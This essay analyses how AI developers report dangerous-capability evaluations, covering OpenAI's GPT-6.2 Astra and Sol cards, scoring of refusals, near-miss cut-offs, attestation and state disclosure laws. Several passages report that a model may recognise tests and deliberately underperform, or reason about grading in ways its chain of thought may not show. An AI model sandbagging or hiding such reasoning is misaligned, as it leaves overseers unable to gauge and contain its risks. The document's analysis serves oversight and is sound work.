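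The five tests have no common unit. A debugging task yields a right or wrong diagnosis, KernelGen a speed, and MLE-Bench a rank. No formula determines how large a speedup in NanoGPT training would make up for a mediocre rank on MLE-Bench. Someone has to weigh the results, and thezvi considered the tests good enough only when combined with what OpenAI's staff had learned from using the models in their own work. The company can consider that experience in its verdict, but no table of scores includes it.

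Most people will hear about the verdict without seeing any scores. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a one-minute news item published the day after the launch, gave both models' levels in all three areas but no scores. Its readers learned that OpenAI had rated Astra and Sol differently, but not that the two models were close on one measure and far apart on others.

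### When the scores change and the statement does not

In biology, GPT-6.2 was rated High, as GPT-6 Astra had been. According to thezvi, the new models did slightly worse than before on the tests for the High threshold and made a small net gain on the tests for Critical. If those results are accurate, ability hardly changed, and the unchanged verdict reflects that well. But thezvi suspected that Astra had recognised the tests and held back, and neither the scores nor the verdict rules this out.

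OpenAI also announced that it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology, and was working out four representative scenarios to guide its safeguards. Readers can learn from this announcement, though it is neither a score nor a verdict, that the company considers Critical close enough to plan for. They could not have guessed that from the scores, which barely changed.

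The card also includes biology tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. Turner (2026) describes several of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about a biology experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and originality separately.

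OpenAI included EUREKA-Bench because it thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. But without a cut-off, readers cannot tell what score should worry them or how far a model is from it. Bio-Probe has only 21 experiments, so readers should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from a small difference between two models.

The card's layout helps with this problem. In each risk area, OpenAI lists the evaluations it used to assess a threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests it relied on for its verdict and which it added as background. The headings also show which thresholds OpenAI tested for: High and Critical in biology, Critical in cybersecurity, and High in self-improvement.

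### How much method a score needs

A published number needs a description of the test conditions to count as quantitative reporting. In the Zero Energy test, a configuration error meant that both Astras started with more access to the network's internal systems than AISI had intended, though without any login credentials. Without that detail, readers could take "twelve successes out of twelve" to mean that the model broke into a company from outside, when it started from a position that a real attacker would first have had to reach. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test from both outside and inside the network in future.

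Readers need three facts to interpret the score. The configuration error made the test easier than it should have been. AISI also tested the models without the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have, so ordinary users could not expect the same help. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since the models' behaviour suggested that they could do more. If AISI is right, better elicitation would produce an even stronger performance.

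A model's score also depends on its *reasoning effort*, the amount of thinking it does before it answers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the single score for each test with a curve showing how performance changed with reasoning effort. In the invented example, B might solve 45 tasks at low effort, 58 at medium and 66 at the highest setting. "Below the cut-off" would be true at low and medium effort but false at the highest. A company that published only the medium-effort score would be reporting a true figure while hiding the result that matters most for a determined attacker.

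The version of the model tested also matters. OpenAI's chart of how the first Astra did on recent V8 flaws showed results with the access that approved security professionals get through the Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary customers use a more restricted configuration.

These differences make it risky to construct a trend from old reports. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at the time. Comparing numbers from the same report is safer because the company is more likely to have run the models under the same conditions. For example, the figures of 31.5% and 53.5% for the two Astras are more useful compared with each other than with a figure from a different month.

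### What OpenAI published in each document

How much a reader learns about a model also depends on which document they read. OpenAI described the first Astra in several documents, only some of which included scores for dangerous capabilities. The table compares these documents with the GPT-6.2 card.

| Document | Risk area | Threshold statement | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment of Astra, 7 August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Cannot rule out Critical | None |
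| *Path to Astra*, 1 September | Cybersecurity | Critical | 100% on ExploitBench, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on newer flaws |
| *Safety overview*, 3 September | Cybersecurity | Critical | None |
| GPT-6 Astra card | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Four tests with their cut-offs |
| GPT-6.2 card, 17 November | Biology and chemistry | High for both models | Tests for High and for Critical |
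| GPT-6.2 card | Cybersecurity | Critical for both models | Tests for Critical |
| GPT-6.2 card | AI self-improvement | High for Astra, below High for Sol | Five tests |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* gives a figure for a reassuring trend, Astra's better behaviour, but only a label for a worrying one, its hacking ability. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

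To extend the comparison to other companies, readers can start with Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which indexes 28 model reports from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, up to September 2026. It helps to check the reports one risk area at a time, since a company may publish detailed scores for cybersecurity and a single sentence for biology. It also helps to note whether each score has a cut-off, because without one readers can compare models but cannot tell how close a model came to the threshold.

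## Why a company might publish only the statement, and who sees the scores

A company that reports "not crossed" usually has the scores already and could include them with almost no extra work. When it leaves them out, readers may suspect an embarrassing result. There are also legitimate reasons to withhold scores, and the most serious is that publishing them could help someone who wants to cause harm.

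### What an attacker could learn from a score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that some details could create "information/attention hazards". An information hazard gives people dangerous know-how, while an attention hazard points them to a dangerous possibility they might have overlooked.

The risk of publishing scores is that an attacker choosing among ten models could use them to find the most helpful one and, if the company breaks the scores down by task, to see which parts of the work to leave to the model. The scores themselves convey almost no know-how. For example, reading that a model answered 56% of virology questions correctly doesn't teach anyone how to grow a virus.

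This risk is greatest for a near miss. The invented model B, for example, solved 58 tasks when the cut-off was 60. The company reported "not crossed" and did not have to add safeguards. If it publishes the score, attackers learn something the verdict alone would hide, that B is almost as capable as models with much stronger protection. This argument for withholding scores holds even if the company is honest.

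The argument is weaker if attackers can find the best model for themselves, and Bowen and colleagues showed that this may be easy. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that probe for dangerous knowledge but seldom trigger a refusal. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. An attacker would therefore have preferred GPT-4o, and the researchers learned this without access to the companies' private versions.

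A threshold statement also attracts attention. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, it told hackers which model was worth stealing. Companies publish these statements anyway because the public needs the information.

Whether a detail is hazardous depends on what an attacker could do with it. The table sorts the contents of a typical test report on that basis.

| Detail | What an attacker could do with it | Hazardous? |
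|---|---|---|
| Test questions with correct answers | Learn how to fix a failed procedure | Yes, and later models may train on them, which spoils the test |
| Prompts and tools that drew out the most dangerous help | Try them on the public model | Yes |
| Separate scores for each step of making a weapon | See which steps the model can help with | Sometimes |
| Total score and cut-off | Compare models | Slightly, mainly for a near miss |
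| Number of tasks, standard error and treatment of refusals | Almost nothing | No |
| Time spent on testing | Almost nothing | No |
| Disagreement among the company's experts | Almost nothing | No |

The details in the last three rows could embarrass a company by showing, for example, that it tested for only two days or that its own biologists disputed the verdict. But they give an attacker no real help, so a company that withholds them needs a reason other than security.

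Publishing a total score doesn't require publishing the test. OpenAI gave Astra's scores and the cut-offs for four biology tests, and AISI gave success rates and costs for the attack on its simulated network without providing instructions for it. A company could withhold a near miss and still publish the harmless details in the rest of the table.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge another security problem. A thief who stole a helpful-only model built for testing would get one that refuses nothing. This is a reason to guard the model closely and limit who can use it, but not to hide the score.

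Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A detailed result can show competitors how the company tests its models, or where a model is weak. These concerns may be legitimate, but a company that calls them "security" makes it harder for readers to believe the company when it withholds results because of a real hazard.

### Is a verdict easier to enforce?

A safety framework ties a company's duties to its verdict on a model, so outsiders can hold the company to those duties. Once a company announces that a model has reached High, anyone can ask where the promised safeguards are. If it published only a dozen scores, it could point to whichever looked best and argue that the others did not matter.

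A company can publish the rule, the verdict and the scores together. Adding the scores does not weaken the promise, and it lets outsiders check whether the company followed its own rule. Outsiders most need the scores when the threshold is in words, because the scores help show how the company has interpreted a word such as "meaningful". Critics were able to catch xAI applying its honesty rule loosely because xAI had published both a numerical limit and the model's results.

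Publishing only the verdict may also be legally safer for the company. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. "The model did not cross our threshold" is partly a judgement, so it would be harder to prove false than a plain fact such as "The model solved 58 of 100 tasks." A cautious lawyer might advise publishing only the verdict, but that would make the company less accountable.

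### Would readers misunderstand the scores?

Readers could misunderstand the scores. A headline that a model "scored 63% on a bioweapons test" sounds alarming whether or not the model could help a novice make a weapon. Experts can struggle too, because companies and researchers often leave out the information needed to interpret a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of them. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% limit about half the time.

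These figures are a good reason to distrust a bare number, but withholding it gives readers even less information. Reuel and colleagues instead built a tool that presents the same evidence differently to researchers and to everyone else. A company can do the same in a model report by putting the verdict and a plain explanation in the summary, and the scores and methods further on for those who want them.

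Verdicts can be misunderstood too, since many people will take "not crossed" to mean "safe", which it doesn't. A company worried about confusing the public should explain its verdict anyway, and the scores would help it do so.

### A low bar for companies that publish nothing

The last argument is that accepting a simple statement might persuade more companies to report. A company with mediocre results may prefer to stay silent if the only acceptable report is a full table of scores. Bowen and colleagues found no dangerous capability results in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2, so even a bare statement would have been an improvement.

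*Coarse Grades*, a 2018 paper by the economists Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen, makes a general version of this argument. Certifiers that measure quality precisely often announce only a broad grade, such as a pass. The paper's explanation is that exact grades discourage middling applicants, who would rather stay uncertified than have their exact quality known. Broad grades bring those applicants in, and the public can learn more overall even though it learns less about each one.

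Suppose, for example, that the quality of firms is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and certification costs a firm 0.4 in the same units. The public cannot see quality directly, so it values each uncertified firm at the average quality of all uncertified firms.

With exact grades, a firm applies only if its quality exceeds the average of the firms that stay out by at least 0.4, the cost of applying. If every firm below quality *q* stays out, their average is *q*/2, so a firm at *q* gains *q*/2 by applying. That gain equals the cost when *q* = 0.8, so only the best fifth of firms apply, and the public cannot tell the other four-fifths apart.

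Now suppose the certifier announces only whether a firm's quality is above 0.5. Firms that pass have an average quality of 0.75, and the rest average 0.25. A pass is therefore worth 0.5, more than it costs, so every firm in the top half applies.

We can measure the public's remaining ignorance by the average squared error of its estimates. A group of firms spread evenly over a range of width *w* adds *w*³/12 to this error.

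| Cost of certification | Error with exact grades | Error with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8³/12 = 0.043 | 2 × 0.5³/12 = 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.2³/12 = 0.0007 | 0.021 |

Pass-or-fail grading halves the error at the higher cost, but exact grades are about thirty times better at the lower cost, because nearly every firm applies anyway. The two schemes are equally informative at a cost of about 0.31.

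The argument therefore depends on certification being expensive, which it isn't for the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already test their models under their own safety frameworks, so publishing the results adds little to the cost. The argument applies much better to a developer that has never run such tests, because it would have to hire specialists, build the tests and perhaps train a helpful-only model.

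The public must also think worse of companies that stay silent. If everyone in the example expected no firm to apply, the public would value an uncertified firm at 0.5. Passing would raise a firm's value only to 0.75, and that gain of 0.25 wouldn't cover the cost of 0.4, so nobody would apply. AI may be closer to this outcome, since developers around the world adopted DeepSeek's models anyway. A dangerous capability score might even attract some customers, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to people who fix them.

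The example also assumes an honest certifier that applies one standard to everyone. AI companies set their own thresholds and announce their own verdicts, so a "pass" under a lenient threshold looks the same as one under a strict threshold.

The low bar also works less well if companies may add scores voluntarily. Companies with good results will publish them, readers will suspect those that don't, and companies with middling results will again have a reason to stay out. This pressure to publish is useful among large developers that have to report anyway, since they can't escape it by staying silent. Coarse reporting therefore makes the most sense as a first step for newcomers that no law covers, and the case for it is a poor reason for a company that has published scores before to stop.

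### Letting someone else see the results

Bowen and colleagues suggested a way for independent experts to examine details that would pose a security risk if published. Companies would give their full methods and results to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute. The institute would write a public summary, and the company would include it in the model report.

They also wanted governments to have access to the models themselves, including versions without safeguards. An institute that sees only a company's results has to trust the company's testing. With access to the model, it can repeat a test or try a better way to elicit the model's capabilities. Bowen and colleagues point to Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

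In their STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company publish its evaluation in detail and withhold only what is sensitive. The company gives the withheld details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. For model B, the company might publish the score, the cut-off and the number of tasks, but withhold its sample question because the answer would help someone make a toxin. The third party would then confirm that it had seen the question.

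The two proposals differ in who explains the results to the public. Bowen and colleagues would have the institute write the summary, while STREAM has the company write the report and the third party vouch for the parts that readers cannot see. STREAM gives the public more to check, but an institute's summary is better suited to a test so sensitive that publishing even the total score would be hazardous.

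McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when the public relies on a company's own evidence. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Outside reviewers are more likely to catch such conduct if they see the original data and not only the company's account of them.

An attestation, the third party's public statement about what it has seen, can be nearly worthless or very informative. "We received the company's results" confirms only that there were results. For model B, a good attestation might read: "We reviewed all 100 tasks and the model's answers. The score was below the cut-off, but by less than the margin of error. We agree that the evidence does not show the model crossed the threshold, but it does not rule this out." Readers would then know how close the model came without seeing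 the score. The attestation should also disclose who paid for the review, whether the reviewer could run its own tests, and whether the company could edit the statement.

Attestation has its own weaknesses. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. The institute also becomes a target for thieves because it holds dangerous results from several companies. And a reviewer without enough specialists may approve whatever the company sends. Legal rights of access would help with the first problem but not the other two.

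### Europe's model reports

The EU's Code of Practice is the closest existing example of confidential disclosure. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report that includes their evaluation results. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, proposes that a company could use this same report to meet American auditing requirements.

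Bowen and colleagues praised the Code's second draft because it required companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. The final text, from July 2025, keeps a version of this requirement, under which a company must compare the risks with its safeguards in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. Telling the AI Office only that a threshold was "not crossed" would therefore be far too little.

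The public is entitled to much less. A signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but the company may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken its protections. A threshold statement could serve as the description of the results, but the company would still have to describe its safeguards. European officials may therefore know how far a model is from a threshold when the public doesn't.

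### What California requires

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its fuller reporting duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its safety framework

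A company can put all this in its usual model report. A one-sentence threshold statement would not comply, because at most it summarises the results. But the law doesn't require scores, so a page that described the tests in general terms, named the outside evaluators and concluded "not crossed" could well be enough. A developer below the revenue limit has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

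A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that too many redactions could undermine their disclosures. But a company that writes a summary without scores may have nothing to redact. On a plain reading of the law, it could then omit the scores without giving a reason, while a company that blacked out one number in a full report would have to justify the redaction.

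The state doesn't automatically receive the scores either. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries don't cover the tests for a public release. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements while the bill was under discussion, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

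*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for this lack of checking. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation, so an employee who knew that a company had misrepresented a score could tell the attorney general.

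### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists the duties the Act shares with the California and Illinois laws, including transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CCIA, a technology trade association, compared the California and New York bills and noted that both allowed redactions and neither required outside audits. A bare threshold statement would probably not satisfy the New York law, for the same reason as in California, but a fuller summary without scores might.

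Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which summarises the version that passed the legislature. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

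The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, requires the published summaries to cover the same four subjects as in California and to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying. It pays for the audit, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings.

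The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a short summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The amendment also requires the company to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the complete evidence.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit confirms whether a company complies with its own standards. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its framework exactly, even if the framework's cut-off was badly chosen. The auditor could also discover that a company had reported "not crossed" when its own rule required "crossed", which nobody could learn from the statement alone.

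| Rules | What the public gets | What others get | Is a bare "not crossed" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of results and safeguards, where necessary | The AI Office gets the full Model Report | No |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of assessments, results, outside involvement and other steps | The state gets summaries about internal use | No, but a longer summary without scores may be |
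| New York RAISE Act | A transparency report and a safety framework | The state gets incident reports | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four summaries as in California, and from 2028 a redacted audit report | The auditor gets the necessary materials, and the state gets summaries about internal use | No, but a longer summary without scores may be |

### How much detail is enough?

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This is meant to produce evidence that can guide later policy while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers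 to settle on detailed rules.

A summary without scores can satisfy the wording of SB 53 and still do little for that purpose. If every large developer reported "not crossed" for three years, legislators could not tell from those reports whether the models had improved or how soon they might need a stricter law. The scores would show them the trend, even if developers shared them confidentially.

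Singer and colleagues say California must decide early how detailed safety frameworks have to be, and they expect this and other early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also think California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", since a right to verify claims is of little use without people who can verify them. If frameworks had to state a company's tests and cut-offs in advance, readers of even a short threshold statement would know which results the company had compared with which numbers.

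In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that could receive confidential results and attest to them. But if Congress copied only the states' requirement to publish summaries, companies could still keep the scores to themselves.

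## Checking whether the evidence supports the statement

Most people other than auditors and regulators will have only the model report, but it often contains enough to judge whether the company's verdict follows from its results. Readers can start with the cut-off and the test, then look at how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, whether the model could have recognised the test, and who made the final decision.

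### Strong scores beside claims of safety

In mid-2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he compared what each company claimed with the results it had published. This method still works, although the models are now several generations old. He found that the scores often looked strong, and that the companies mostly hadn't explained why such scores meant the models were safe.

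| Model | The company's claim about weapons | Published evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but not there yet | Four tests. One was nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three | Why these results put o3 below High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Does not yet consistently help people past the key bottlenecks | Six multiple-choice tests | Human scores for comparison, and any cut-off |
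| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the threshold for stronger safeguards | Many results, some with cut-offs | What most of the cut-offs meant, and which tests decided the verdict |

Anthropic accepted that the larger Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker. But Sonnet 4 could be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

The cybersecurity claims had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to find hidden text. Its deep research tool solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI never said what percentage would have been enough. DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to make its claim plausible, but it gave no cut-offs either.

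Stein-Perlman wanted companies to say which results would change their conclusions. Otherwise, a company can publish the same reassuring statement whatever its model scores.

Nobody replied on behalf of the companies in the comments on the post. One commenter defended very high cut-offs, arguing that the tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, so even an excellent score is weak evidence of practical usefulness. But the commenter couldn't see why, in that case, Anthropic considered one Claude 4 model possibly dangerous and the other not. When someone asked "So what?", Stein-Perlman answered that he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much in practice.

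OpenAI's position changed within months, though not in reply to him. In June 2025, its head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High (Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, while admitting in the *GPT-5 System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A company that treats a model as High without such evidence no longer has to explain why the model's strong scores are harmless.

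OpenAI's 2026 reports also fix some of the faults. The GPT-6 Astra card gives and explains its cut-offs for the four main biology tests, but readers still can't work out the verdict from the scores because OpenAI weighs them by judgement. The card also doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal test of hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card had "barely any details" about this test.

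### A cut-off fixed in advance

A company that sees the scores before choosing the cut-off can set it wherever it likes. Readers can check for this by looking for the same cut-off in an earlier report.

GPT-Rosalind-6 passes this check on at least one test. OpenAI released this biology model to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, OpenAI used the same 80% cut-off it had published for Astra eight weeks earlier.

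OpenAI published Astra's scores on the three new tests for Critical capability in biology in the same report as the provisional cut-offs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set the cut-offs before it saw the scores. Later models' results on these tests will be easier to judge, provided OpenAI keeps the cut-offs.

A cut-off can be a bad one even if it was published long ago. Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's biology cut-offs "absurd", and publishing them earlier would not have made them more sensible.

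### Resemblance to the threat

One way to judge how closely a test resembles the threat is to ask what an attacker would still have to do after the model passed it. Gemini's six multiple-choice tests left out most of that work, including getting materials and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

Some testers are moving to more realistic tasks. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe this change at SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. In 2025 it focused on tools that measure whether a model expands people's ability to do harm, not just whether it knows biology. In one test, a model tries to get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

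Even success on a realistic task may not be much use to an attacker. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model found a way past certain screening systems, but SecureBio judged that a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. Both Astra models got through AISI's simulated network, but Mathur reports that AISI noted a real attacker would also have to avoid or outpace any security team watching.

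### Saturated tests

Once a test is saturated, a company can no longer use it to rule out an ability. The company should say so and replace the test, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench.

In its 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that its LAB-Bench biology test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not repeat this warning for Claude 4 later that year and reported only that the models were below the threshold. Anyone reading the Claude 4 report alone would have missed the problem, so it helps to look up each test in the company's previous report.

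A model can also score high by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. To check for this, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) used both the Virology Capabilities Test and a newer version that is harder to pass this way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on each, so shortcuts are unlikely to explain much of its lead over human experts, whose baseline on the original test is 21.6%.

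### Elicitation and refusals

Different testers can get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. But METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, so the testers' results for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should also have explained why.

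The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing such a task.

Whether a company should allow a model several attempts in a test depends on how easily an attacker can recognise a good answer. A hacker can often tell within minutes whether an exploit works, so they lose little time on nine failures. Someone following biology advice may need weeks in a laboratory to find out that it was wrong, so one attempt may be a fairer test.

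A model's score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 70 right. Its score is 42% if refusals count as wrong, 60% if the tester leaves them out, and 72% if they count as correct. OpenAI counts them as correct when it compares a biology score with a cut-off, but SecureBio leaves them out. The two organisations could therefore report scores 12 points apart for the same answers.

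Leaving refusals out of scores can make comparisons between models unfair. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored the model it was testing on two question sets, but only on the questions they answered. They had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in those sets. If they mostly refused the harder questions, their scores were too high.

GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how much difference refusals made to Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test, because the two models have the same weights.

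| Model | Questions refused | Score without credit for refusals | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

If OpenAI ran the test in the same way both times, the figures for GPT-Rosalind-6 narrow the range for the underlying ability from 63–90% to 78–85%. In that case, Astra's adjusted score of 90% was at least five points too high, and its unadjusted score of 63% was at least 15 points too low. The narrower range still includes the 80% cut-off, so the test does not show whether the model is above or below it.

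### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a real user. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI revised the Astra card to emphasise that its measurements cover only the metagaming that the model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. A low count could mean that the model rarely thinks about being graded, or that it rarely writes such thoughts down.

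GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so this alone doesn't show that its scores are too low. A company could check by comparing the model's scores on runs with and without such signs. If the model does worse when the signs are present, readers would have reason to distrust a low result.

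Another remedy is to train the model further on the dangerous task, so that it is less able to hold back. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest this might work when people can supply correct examples, such as known security flaws. It doesn't work for abilities people lack, because there are no examples to train on. The method is therefore more promising for a threshold about known weapons than for one about entirely new threats.

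### Who judged, and who disagreed

OpenAI's leadership has the final say and doesn't have to publish its advisers' objections, so readers have to look outside the company for disagreement. Stein-Perlman observed that outside tests sometimes suggested stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests did.

The GPT-6.2 card does better on this check because OpenAI included outside assessments that did not all agree with its own. One of these came from SecureBio, which got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and later published its own account.

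### The dispute over GPT-6.2's biology results

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra was hardly better at dangerous biology than GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, reportedly found large improvements. The findings of SecureBio, another outside evaluator, were closer to OpenAI's.

| Evaluator | Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests for High | Slightly worse |
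| OpenAI | Tests for Critical | Small net gain |
| SecureBio | Virology, original and newer versions | About 3 points higher |
| SecureBio | Human pathogens | Modestly higher |
| SecureBio | Molecular biology | Lower |
| SecureBio | Highly specialised biology | Lower |
| SecureBio | Getting past DNA screening | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |
| Sequitur Research | Its own evaluation | Reportedly much better |

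Two outside experts also reportedly found the new model weak overall at thinking up threats.

SecureBio summed up its results as "mixed changes" with no distinct step change. In its chart of virology scores, the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that it tested scored between about 59% and 62%. The three-point gain over the older model is about as large as the spread among versions of the new one, which supports a cautious reading of the results.

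The evaluators may have disagreed because they tested different skills. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims clear gains in science. The new Astra scored nine percentage points higher than the old one on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well a model does scientific work on a computer. It also set a record on an index that includes interpreting real biological data. A model could improve at this kind of work without getting better at answering difficult questions, and an evaluator who tested practical work would then see a larger gain.

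But SecureBio also tested practical work, and the new model did slightly worse at getting past DNA screening. Refusals can't explain the drop, because SecureBio used "railfree" versions of both models, which have no biological safeguards. The new model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or the three-point difference may be due to chance.

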